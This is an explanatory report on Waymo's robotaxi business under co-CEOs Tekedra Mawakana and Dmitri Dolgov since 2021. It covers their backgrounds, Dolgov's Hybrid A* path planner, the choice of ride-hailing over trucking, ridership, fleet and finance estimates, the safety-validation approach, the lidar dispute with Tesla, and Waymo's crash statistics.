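# Waymo under co-CEOs Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov since 2021

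## Who are Waymo's two chief executives, and why did the company appoint a pair?

Waymo is an American company, majority-owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, that develops self-driving cars and sells rides in them. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, and by August 2026 they were running in about a dozen US cities, according to Michael McDowell (2026) of Stanford's business school. Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov have shared the job of chief executive since April 2021. Mawakana is a lawyer who built her career in technology policy, and Dolgov is an engineer who has worked on the project since Google started it in 2009.

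Waymo doesn't build cars. It makes the Waymo Driver, the sensors, computers and software that it fits to other companies' vehicles. One of the sensors is lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Mawakana told Stevens (2020), in *Waymo Chief Operating Officer Tekedra Mawakana*, that the company's own lidar can assess objects 300 metres away, in glaring sun or on a moonless night. Waymo One is the company's ride-hailing service for the public. The company also launched Waymo Via, a trucking and delivery business, in 2020 and has since closed it.

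The project began when about a dozen Google engineers put off-the-shelf sensors and a PC into a Prius to see how hard it would be to make the car drive itself, according to Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). In 2012 the team lent employees cars that could handle a freeway from ramp to ramp, and told them to stay alert in case they had to take over. But people shaved, put on make-up and turned round to plug things in, as Mawakana, who joined in 2017, told a Stanford audience in May 2026. By early 2013 the team had decided to build only cars that never need a human to take over. This made the engineering much harder and meant that the project would one day have to ask governments to allow cars with nobody at the wheel.

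In 2015 Google hired John Krafcik, a former head of Hyundai's American business, to run the project. That year Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a car with no driver. The project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet, in December 2016. It put cars with no one behind the wheel on public roads around Phoenix in 2017 and launched Waymo One there in December 2018, at first with safety drivers in most of the cars. In October 2020 it opened a fully driverless service to the public.

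### The handover of April 2021

Krafcik stepped down on 2 April 2021. FreightWaves called the announcement a surprise in *Krafcik steps down as CEO of autonomous driving leader Waymo*. Krafcik gave personal reasons in *Capstone of my career*, an email to staff that Waymo put on its blog, writing that after five and a half years he looked forward to resting, seeing old friends and family, and travelling. He would stay on as an adviser. In a separate LinkedIn farewell, which The Detroit Bureau quoted, he linked the timing to Waymo's progress, saying that Waymo One was now open to everyone in its Phoenix launch area and the Waymo Driver had reached its fifth generation.

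John Krafcik, the departing chief executive, gave one reason for having two people replace him. Mawakana, then chief operating officer, and Dolgov, then chief technology officer, had "complementary skill sets and experiences" and had worked closely together for years. He added that they had the full confidence of Waymo's board and Alphabet's leadership. In a reply printed below his statement, the pair thanked him and promised to "build, deploy, and commercialize the Waymo Driver". Neither he nor they explained why the board had not chosen just one of them.

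The company's condition at the time suggests why it appointed a pair. Two weeks into the job, Mawakana told Tech Brew, in *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana Talks Future of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), that Waymo One was giving hundreds of rides a week, all of them driverless. According to figures she gave Stevens, Waymo had provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week before the pandemic, including those booked through Lyft, but only 5% to 10% of them, or 50 to 200, were driverless. The driverless service had therefore grown, but it was still small and operated only in metropolitan Phoenix.

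Waymo's finances were also a concern. The company had raised $3.25 billion in its first round of outside investment. But NDTV reported that analysts valued it at about $30 billion, compared with Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate of $175 billion, and that it had probably never made a profit. Alphabet's "Other Bets", the group of ventures that includes Waymo, had lost nearly $13 billion in three years.

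Waymo's new leaders therefore had to make the system work in harder places than suburban Phoenix and persuade the authorities there to allow it. When an interviewer at Stanford asked Mawakana in 2026 for the biggest obstacle to driverless cars in the United States, she named both whether the technology is ready and whether regulators have worked out what to do about it. In 2021 Waymo had one senior executive with long experience in the technology and another with long experience in regulation. Nobody at the company gave this as the reason for appointing a pair, but it fits the description "complementary" better than any general theory of shared leadership does.

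### Mawakana: from telecoms law to Waymo

Mawakana left Columbia Law School in 1996, the year Congress rewrote US telecommunications law. She later recalled at Stanford that one open question then was what rules would let the owner of a cable television programme send it over the internet. She began at Steptoe & Johnson, a Washington law firm, moved to Startec, a telecommunications company, and then spent about twelve years at AOL. In 2013 she became deputy general counsel at Yahoo, where she ran the Washington office, and in 2016 she took charge of eBay's global government relations.

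A Waymo recruiter spent a year persuading Tekedra Mawakana to join the company. She joined in 2017, and The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives her title as vice president of public policy and government affairs. She had led people on five continents at eBay but started at Waymo with "a team of one".

Mawakana took on the problem that US law presumes a human driver. The federal government regulates vehicle safety and the states regulate drivers, and both sets of rules make this assumption. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Tekedra Mawakana, Co-CEO of Waymo*, a 2026 interview, she said that some laws require a vision test, which the Waymo Driver cannot take, and that some places still require two hands on the steering wheel. Even cities that welcomed Waymo tended to assume that somebody in the car would hold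 a driving licence, and she had to point out that such a rule would exclude people who cannot drive, who have the most to gain.

Much of the rest was persuasion. Waymo made cardboard virtual-reality goggles and took them to Congress so that people there could look around the inside of a driverless car. Mawakana now jokes at her own expense that the goggles needed explaining too. Waymo also formed partnerships with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Safety Council, and groups for older and blind people, all of which had their own reasons to want driverless cars. Mawakana openly acknowledges that Waymo benefits because these groups speak up for it when something happens.

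In Mawakana's first years at Waymo, California's motor vehicle department gave the company the state's first permit to test cars with no driver. It is hard to judge how much of that was due to her, since most of the public information about her policy work comes from her.

Still, the case for promoting someone from the policy side of the company is fairly plain. Mawakana told Sixth Street that a policy specialist can improve a company's results by keeping regulation from sharply raising its costs, or by "actually opening a market". Waymo, unlike most technology companies, needed regulators' permission to open its markets. In California, for instance, it cannot sell a driverless ride without approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits the testing and deployment of driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which permits companies to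 carry passengers in them.

By then her work also extended beyond policy. She became chief operating officer in 2019 after serving as chief external officer, and Stevens says her duties included operations, business development, marketing and turning the technology into a business.

### Dolgov: from Moscow to the Google project

Dolgov grew up in the Soviet Union and finished high school in the United States. In 1994 he went back to Russia to study, he told John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint. He earned two degrees in physics and mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, then returned to the United States for a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan.

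Dolgov's thesis was about how several agents should make decisions when they can't be sure what will happen. One equation in it, the state-action value function, still appears in Waymo's research papers. It scores an action by the long-run results you can expect if you take it now and then follow your usual strategy. A driver faces this kind of decision when choosing whether to pull out or wait for the next gap. Dolgov told Michigan Engineering that the thesis was largely theoretical and applied to simplified problems.

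Dolgov later worked on self-driving cars at Toyota's research institute in Ann Arbor and at Stanford, where he was a postdoctoral researcher. In 2007 he joined Stanford's team for the Urban Challenge, a race for self-driving cars held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers laid out a fake city on an abandoned air base and filled it with robot cars and human drivers. Dolgov calls the event "a light bulb moment" in George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver*.

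*Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues, 2008) explains how Stanford's car, Junior, found its way across parking lots and other places without lanes. The method, Hybrid A*, has to bring a car to a given spot, facing a given direction, while its sensors are still detecting what is in between.

It builds on A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. A* lays a grid over the map and searches outward from the start, continuing from the cell with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching that cell and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Plain A* moves between the centres of cells, so its paths are straight lines joined at sharp corners. A car can't follow them because it can't pivot on the spot or slide sideways.

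Hybrid A* keeps the grid but stores an exact position and heading in each cell, without rounding to the centre. Each cell covers half a metre by half a metre of ground and five degrees of heading, which comes to about 7.4 million cells over the 160-metre square in which Junior planned. From any position it has reached, the program simulates a short movement, forwards or in reverse, with the steering held at a particular angle, and stores where the car would end up. The car can therefore drive every step in the finished path. The program penalises reversing and switching between forward and reverse. Because it merges slightly different positions that fall in the same cell, it can miss the best path.

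Most of the speed comes from a good choice of h. The team calculated two estimates and used whichever was larger:

- The shortest path for a car with a limited turning circle if there were no obstacles at all. This needs no sensor data, so the team could compute it in advance.
- The shortest way round the known obstacles for something that can move in any direction. This exposes dead ends before the slower search wanders into them.

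In one example, the program examined 21,515 positions when it used straight-line distance as the estimate, and 1,465 when it used the first of the two estimates. On a map with dead ends, it examined 68,730 positions with the first estimate alone and 10,588 with both.

Because the program tries only certain steering angles, it would never land exactly on the target. So from time to time, and more often as it gets close, it computes the ideal curve from its current position to the target, ignoring obstacles, and uses that curve if it hits nothing.

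What comes out is drivable but full of needless swerves. A second stage treats the path as a string of points and nudges them about to reduce four penalties: for being near obstacles, for hitting them, for bends tighter than the car can manage, and for abrupt changes from one point to the next. The first of these took some invention. If the penalty simply rises as obstacles get closer, a narrow gap looks impassable, since everything inside it is close to something. Dolgov and colleagues used this instead:

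ρ = α/(α + d) × v/(d + v) × (D − d)²/D²

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v is the distance to the line midway between obstacles, D is the range beyond which obstacles add no penalty, and α sets how quickly the penalty fades. The penalty is 1 at an obstacle, where d is zero, and falls to zero on the midway line, where v is zero, however narrow the gap.

A last pass adds more points to keep the steering from jerking. The whole cycle took 50 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough to replan whenever the sensors detected something new. Dolgov and colleagues call Junior's performance "flawless" and illustrate it with U-turns on blocked roads and a parking manoeuvre from the race, but they don't report testing the planner directly against another.

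Dolgov was among the dozen or so people who started the project at Google in 2009. He became its head of software in 2016 and then, as Waymo's chief technology officer, led the development of all the self-driving hardware and software, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dmitri Dolgov*. He told George that Junior's broad layout of sensors, perception and planning has lasted, but that the AI of 2007 and the AI of today have "nothing in common".

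### Who does what

The new chief executives kept roughly to their old jobs. A year in, Mawakana told Pam Kostka, in *Meet Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana*, that Dolgov "focuses on the development of the Waymo Driver", while she works out how to "commercialize and deploy the tech" and builds trust in the places where the cars run. They decide strategy and rollout together. She thought it "really fair" to ask whether two people can do one job, and could see why it would often be very difficult. But she said they had already worked side by side for years and were good at different things. *Waymo* (Woo, 2025), an organisation chart for The Information, still puts commercialisation and product under Mawakana, and engineering and research under Dolgov.

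Observers in 2021 found the arrangement odd but not alarming. Pete Bigelow of *Automotive News* called the power-sharing "somewhat unusual", and noted that the two worked closely together and had been heavily involved in Waymo's best-known milestones. Others were more interested in the pair's backgrounds. Brad Templeton, who had worked on the Google project with Dolgov, noted in *Waymo CEO Krafcik Steps Down; New Co-CEOs Come From Tech, Not Auto* (2021) that neither came from the car industry. That is broadly right, though Dolgov did spend time in a carmaker's research laboratory. *The National* read the choice as a sign that Waymo wanted to move past its industrial phase. Krafcik had spent much of his tenure striking deals with carmakers, and with those in place the company probably had less need of a car executive at the top.

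The two jobs overlap more than the organisation chart suggests. Waymo's *Dmitri Dolgov*, his official company biography, lists his main focus as the "development and deployment" of the Waymo Driver, and Mawakana also described deployment to Kostka as her job. The overlap is hard to avoid because sending driverless cars into a new city requires both engineering and political judgement. His biography and hers, Waymo's *Tekedra Mawakana*, make each of them responsible for overall strategy, and neither gives one of them final authority.

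## How did Waymo come to concentrate on ride-hailing, and how far has it grown?

When Mawakana and Dolgov took over in April 2021, Waymo was trying to build two businesses on one driving system. Waymo One carried passengers around metropolitan Phoenix. Waymo Via tested Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class on American roads, in California, Arizona, Texas and New Mexico, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo changes course from its self-driving truck ambitions to focus on ride-hailing* (2023). Trucking looked like the safer investment in 2022, when Waymo Via agreed to work with Uber on freight, although Waymo had sued Uber in 2017 for allegedly stealing trade secrets.

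Waymo's truck unit was shrinking before the chief executives announced a focus on ride-hailing. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, TechCrunch reported in January 2023 that Waymo had laid off engineers and support staff in the unit. Google was cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time. On 26 July 2023, Mawakana and Dolgov announced in a Waymo blog post, *Doubling down on Waymo One* (2023), that the company would put its effort and money into ride-hailing.

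The co-CEOs cited "tremendous momentum" in ride-hailing, with demand growing in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and said they wanted ride-hailing to succeed commercially in the near term. They still described trucking as a significant opportunity for later. They didn't mention saving money, though the January cuts suggest that it mattered too.

Waymo gave up its commercial and operational work on trucking and most of the engineering specific to trucks. It kept a project with Daimler Truck to develop a Freightliner with a redundant chassis, which has backups for systems such as steering and brakes so that a single failure can't leave a driverless truck out of control. Mawakana and Dolgov argued that the robotaxis' progress on freeways would still benefit trucks. They wrote that they were pushing back the timeline for trucking, but Waymo has not revived the business.

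Waymo's growth in 2023 was slight by later standards. In a year-end letter to riders, Waymo (2023) reported more than 700,000 passenger trips in the first eleven months of that year, or about 15,000 a week. That was far above the hundreds of rides a week that Mawakana had reported in 2021, but it hardly proved that a mass market existed. The two chief executives bet that ridership would keep growing, and they gave up a possible second source of income to do so.

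The July post left open other uses of the Waymo Driver, including local delivery and private cars. Alphabet later announced a partnership with Toyota to explore selling self-driving cars to private owners, techyes reported. That exploratory work diverts few resources from ride-hailing, where Waymo has put its fleet and its money.

### Paid rides per week

Waymo's main public measure of growth is paid rides per week, which it publishes irregularly and in round numbers. In October 2024 it was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week, according to Fortune (2024). Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), a funding announcement from February, put the number above 400,000. FutureSearch, a forecasting website, has collected the company's other recent figures.

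| Date | Rides per week | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2023 | about 15,000 | average worked out from Waymo's total for the period, which may include unpaid trips |
| October 2024 | more than 100,000 | the company, in Fortune |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | official figure, in FutureSearch |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | Waymo |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | the company, in FutureSearch |
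| 17 November 2026 | "over half a million" | a Waymo spokesperson, in FutureSearch |

Waymo's rides doubled in the eleven months to March 2026, but the company then stopped giving new numbers. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet left the weekly ride figure out of its earnings calls in both July and October. In the July call, Alphabet's chief executive said only two sentences about Waymo, both about a new vehicle (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

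California's data give a clearer picture of those months, because the CPUC makes Waymo report its rides there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that weekly rides in the state reached 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged around 288,000 in July and August. The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Weekly rides then recovered to a record of about 357,000 in September, though this was only 8% above April.

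California therefore supplied roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring. If its share had stayed the same, the national total in September would have been about 540,000. New cities in other states have probably pushed the total somewhat higher, and FutureSearch puts it between 550,000 and 700,000.

That estimate is based partly on mileage, which FutureSearch says rose from about 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. But mileage is an unreliable guide to ridership. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's miles in California rose 18% while its rides fell 3%.

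### Cities, territory and plans abroad

Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. Reports from the autumn give either 13 or 15, and seem to differ mostly because they count on different dates. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 on 1 September, the day Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (Browning, 2026) reported that the company reached its 15th US city later that month. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Waymo's own map listed 15 at the end of October, with 15 more "up next".

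A city can be on that list before everyone there can get a ride. According to its blog, Waymo did not open San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app until 14 October. A week later, it was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas.

Waymo's service areas also differ greatly in size. Its Las Vegas territory covered 24 square miles in October, while Los Angeles had 80 when it opened to everyone in late 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The Phoenix territory reached 180 square miles in May 2023, which Waymo called the largest area in the world for paid driverless rides. In late October 2026, the company set out to add nearly 250 square miles in about a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is about the size of Tesla's entire robotaxi territory in Houston, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi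 coverage in 5 cities*.

In its more ambitious February announcement, Waymo wrote that it was "laying the groundwork" for rides in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added nine, all of them American. That is well short of 20 launches, but it's hard to call it a missed target because "laying the groundwork" could include cities where Waymo has only begun preparing.

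Waymo is still preparing to launch abroad. In August it announced plans for Germany, beginning with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It announced plans for Singapore, Madrid and Toronto in the autumn. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028, a much slower schedule than in some American cities, where it has gone from mapping to paid service in months.

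### What made the growth possible

Waymo's growth was partly due to luck. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until October 2023, when it suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Mawakana and Dolgov couldn't have counted on losing this rival when they chose ride-hailing in July 2023. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 without competition from Cruise, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

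Partnerships with other ride-hailing companies helped Waymo enter new cities. It made deals with Uber for Austin and Atlanta and with Lyft for Nashville, and it hired Moove, a fleet-management company, to look after its cars in Phoenix and Miami. These deals spare Waymo some of the work of finding customers and running depots. But they can't explain most of its growth, because about two-thirds of its rides in spring 2026 were in California, where Waymo sells rides through its own app.

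Alphabet led a $5.6 billion investment round in October 2024, and Waymo said it would use the money to serve more riders and improve its driving system. Fortune reported at the time that Andrew Grant, an analyst at BloombergNEF, thought the money would probably last until Waymo sold shares to the public. But sixteen months later Waymo raised $16 billion from investors at a valuation of $126 billion, about four times what analysts thought it was worth in 2021 but still below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate.

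Waymo named three outside firms, Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, as leaders of the February round. But $13 billion of the money was to come from Waymo's parent, Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Waymo confirmed that Alphabet took part but did not disclose the amount. If Bloomberg's figure is right, outsiders put in about $3 billion, and the $126 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what the wider market would pay than the list of investors suggests.

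In October 2026 Waymo borrowed for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan from a group that included PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Bloomberg reported an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Steve Fieler, the finance chief, said the loan would give Waymo flexibility to "execute with speed". The loan also makes Waymo less dependent on Alphabet, whose shareholders have grown uneasy about the parent company's spending.

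Cheaper vehicles have contributed little to Waymo's growth so far. Until 2026 the company relied on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. In 2025 it announced a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa, Arizona, run with the car-parts maker Magna, where it planned to fit the Waymo Driver to thousands more Jaguars (Waymo, 2025). Waymo intends to replace the Jaguar with the Ojai, a van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and the first vehicle with the sixth-generation Waymo Driver. The Ojai did not open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles until August 2026, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026).

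Waymo then had about 300 Ojais in service, according to ChinaTechNews's *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), which describes them as more cost-effective than the Jaguars. They made up less than a tenth of the fleet. In July Waymo was still testing Hyundai's Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board, and FutureSearch expects the first to join the service in December.

### How many cars, and how hard they work

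Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and planned to reach 3,500 in 2026, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*. It beat that plan, with 3,871 cars by June 2026 and 4,488 in the safety recalls it filed in November. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reported that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, drawing on the same reporting, added a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. There is some reason for caution about these targets, because Jaguar Land Rover announced in 2018 that Waymo had ordered up to 20,000 I-Paces, and eight years later Waymo's whole fleet is less than a quarter of that size.

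At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo's June fleet of 3,871 cars would average about 129 rides per car each week. Waymo drove 3.9 million rider-only miles in a typical week of the second quarter, or about 1,000 miles per car. Rider-only miles are driven with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger.

- 500,000 rides ÷ 7 days ÷ 3,871 cars = about 18 rides per car per day
- 3.9 million miles ÷ 500,000 rides = about 8 miles driven per ride

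The first result is probably a little low, because Waymo announced the 500,000 rides in March, when it had fewer cars. With 3,000 cars, it would be 24 rides per car per day.

Waymo's best-known goal under Mawakana and Dolgov is a million trips a week. Mawakana expected to reach it by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a summary of a Mercury News article, specifies more than a million paid rides a week in the United States alone. Both sources paraphrase her, so it isn't clear whether she was making a forecast or a commitment.

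Waymo will almost certainly miss either version of its target of a million rides a week. At 18 rides per car per day, it would need about 7,700 cars, close to the 8,000 it reportedly wanted by the end of the year. It had 4,488 in November. Even at 24 rides a day, those cars would provide only about 750,000 rides a week.

To get from 400,000 in early February to the goal of a million by the end of December, rides had to grow by about 9% a month, up from about 5% a month over the previous nine months. The jump to 500,000 in March made the goal look possible for a while, but California's order in November barring the cars from freeways ended any remaining chance of reaching it. FutureSearch's central forecast for the next official figure, due in early 2027, is 650,000, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 880,000.

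### Empty miles and losses

The eight miles driven per ride include the distance a car covers to reach a passenger or while it waits for a booking. In California in the third quarter, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles for 4.08 million rides, again about eight miles each, but the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles. Hubbard found that cars drove 47.9% of the miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

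He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using some cars to prepare for new territory, or that it may have spread its cars inefficiently while freeway service was only partly back. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Growth ahead of demand would be the most worrying for a company that plans to quintuple its fleet, because the extra cars would raise costs faster than fare revenue.

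Each fare has to cover the cost of driving nearly twice the distance the passenger travels. Empty miles also take up staff time, because staff elsewhere guide a car when its software can't determine what to do. In California, cars stopped for this remote assistance about four times per 100 rides, and its use rose in line with the miles driven even as the number of rides fell.

None of this is enough to work out whether a ride makes money. That would require the average fare and the cost of the cars, charging, cleaning, repairs and staff. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, only combined results for its Other Bets division. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets took in $372 million and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier.

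The division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's. It rose by 8% over the year while Waymo's rides in California rose by 53%, so either fares make up a modest part of the total or income elsewhere in the division fell. Waymo's share of the division's loss is also hard to determine. If it were half, Waymo would have lost roughly $160 per ride at 500,000 rides a week, but much of that would be spending on research and new cities rather than the cost of providing rides.

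Before the October loan, when Waymo was seeking only $2 billion to $3 billion, a source told Octus, a credit-news service, that the loan would be among the largest financings ever for a company with negative EBITDA. By that account, Waymo was losing money even before interest, tax and the falling value of assets such as its cars, which EBITDA leaves out.

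## How safe do the co-CEOs say the cars must be, and what does the crash evidence show?

Mawakana tends to discuss safety as what the public should demand from companies, while Dolgov treats it as an engineering target. Her best-known statement came in October 2025 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. An interviewer asked her to suppose that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall, but that a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. "Will society accept a death potentially caused by a robot?" the interviewer asked, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Mawakana replied, "I think that society will," and added that the challenge was making sure society holds companies to a high enough standard.

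Mawakana's answer was a prediction about public opinion in a world where robotaxis had already cut deaths. She did not say how many deaths Waymo would tolerate. In *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*, she said the company doesn't think about how many incidents "are allowable". It assumes that bad days will come and plans for them; as she put it, "we don't say whether, we say when". That is candid, but it gives outsiders no figure to judge the company by.

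Mawakana emphasizes disclosure. Asked which companies were making roads safer, she said she didn't know, because "they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets" (O'Kane, 2025, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*). In her view, a company that hides its record has not done enough to "earn the right to make the roads safer".

This suits Waymo, which has the longest record, but she is right about the gap in the data. US companies must report their robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, but not the miles they drive, and without the miles nobody can work out a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from an insurer-funded institute, could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

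### Proof before the driver leaves

Dolgov wants evidence that the cars are safe before Waymo deploys them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sums up this policy as safety that is "proven, not just promised". Dolgov told Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that Waymo requires "superhuman safety", and that before using its San Francisco system in London, it would have to collect local data, adapt the system and validate it.

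Waymo checks its system against twelve criteria before it enters a very different area, adopts a new vehicle or releases important software, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). It also writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it decides for itself what counts as unreasonable.

Some of the evidence comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because all the cases came from human driving, the test can't include crashes that only a self-driving system would cause.

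The training starts with one large AI model, too big to run in a car, that learns how the physical world works and how people behave in traffic. Waymo makes three specialised versions of this model, and each then trains a smaller and faster one:

- The driver turns sensor data into a path for the car.
- The simulator generates traffic for the driver to practise in.
- The critic searches real and simulated trips for notable events and judges how well the car behaved.

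The driver can learn much by imitating people, but Dolgov said that imitation alone isn't enough. Waymo therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which the driver tries different actions in the simulator and the critic's judgements serve as rewards. Replayed recordings of traffic are unsuitable for this, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because the other cars don't react to the driver. In a reactive simulation, a car behind will brake if the Waymo brakes. The newest simulator, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, can start from a real event and continue it with camera and lidar images that it generates.

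Waymo has also tried a much simpler design called EMMA, a general image-and-text model that its researchers trained to produce driving paths from camera images. Dolgov said EMMA drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. Waymo still trains its driving software end to end, so it can use errors in the final path to correct every layer of the model. But it also makes the software explicitly represent things such as objects, roads, signs and speed limits. This makes simulation more efficient and lets a separate program in the car check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and block those that fail.

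Waymo says that without a good critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". The critic is less independent than this suggests, because it is derived from the same large model as the driver and the simulator. If that model gets some arrangement of traffic cones wrong, all three could make the same mistake. Real-world driving and outside scrutiny are the obvious protections against such shared errors.

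### The dispute with Tesla

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. In a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Dolgov conceded that humans drive with just their eyes, so cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. But for a car that is far better than a human, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

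He meant that early progress is a poor guide to where a technology will end up. Engineers count reliability in nines: a system with two nines fails once in 100 attempts, while one with five nines fails once in 100,000. Each extra nine takes roughly ten times the effort of the one before, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). If a team picks the technology with the best early demonstration, that technology may stop improving several nines too soon.

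Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera captured almost nothing but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a branch stuck to a Waymo and the wipers couldn't move it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. He had earlier described on Cheeky Pint how a Waymo passing a stopped bus detected a pedestrian on the far side, because a few lidar pulses had bounced underneath the bus and picked up the movement of the person's feet.

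These cases show that more sensors help in bad conditions, but not at what point a camera-only system would stop improving, and better AI could move that point. According to Stocktwits, Dara Khosrowshahi, whose company Uber works with Waymo, thinks cameras alone could reach superhuman safety "at some point in the future" but that this will be very difficult in the near term.

Tesla argued for relying on cameras alone before Dolgov's talk. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, said in February 2026 that cameras already capture enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem", according to Finviz. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). He has since argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software must choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. He also says lidar works badly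 in snow, rain and dust, Teslarati reported.

Dolgov has a good answer to Musk's objection that sensors can disagree. Waymo's system combines all the sensor data into a single estimate, to which even a noisy signal can contribute, rather than forming a separate picture from each sensor and choosing between them. Musk's objection about weather is stronger. Dolgov accepts that lidar can do better or worse than a camera in fog, depending on the size of the droplets. But this is why Waymo's cars also carry radar, which fog hardly affects.

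Elluswamy also told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", according to a column quoted by dshr (2026), a technology blog. That distance is too short to prove much. On the human benchmark that Waymo uses for Austin, where Tesla started its service, average drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and none about 30% of the time. Even a longer record wouldn't isolate the effect of lidar, because the two companies' cars also differ in software, maps and territory.

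Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* also criticized Tesla's route to full autonomy, without naming the company. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote it, called improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver "a false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* points out that Tesla learns from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. Thirumalai argued that drivers smooth over awkward situations without noticing, so the system never has to handle them alone.

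Dolgov had been milder in March, when he called the step from assistance to full autonomy "a qualitative jump" but declined to say that nobody could make it. Thirumalai told Axios that he was countering a story that AI offers a short cut (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start.

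The false-summit argument is in tension with Dolgov's insistence on proof before deployment. If some dangers appear only once the safety driver is gone, testing with a safety driver cannot find them all. Waymo's first driverless miles in any new setting are therefore partly a test, and other road users share the risk.

### The crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. Its safety page compares the crashes in those miles with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

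| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

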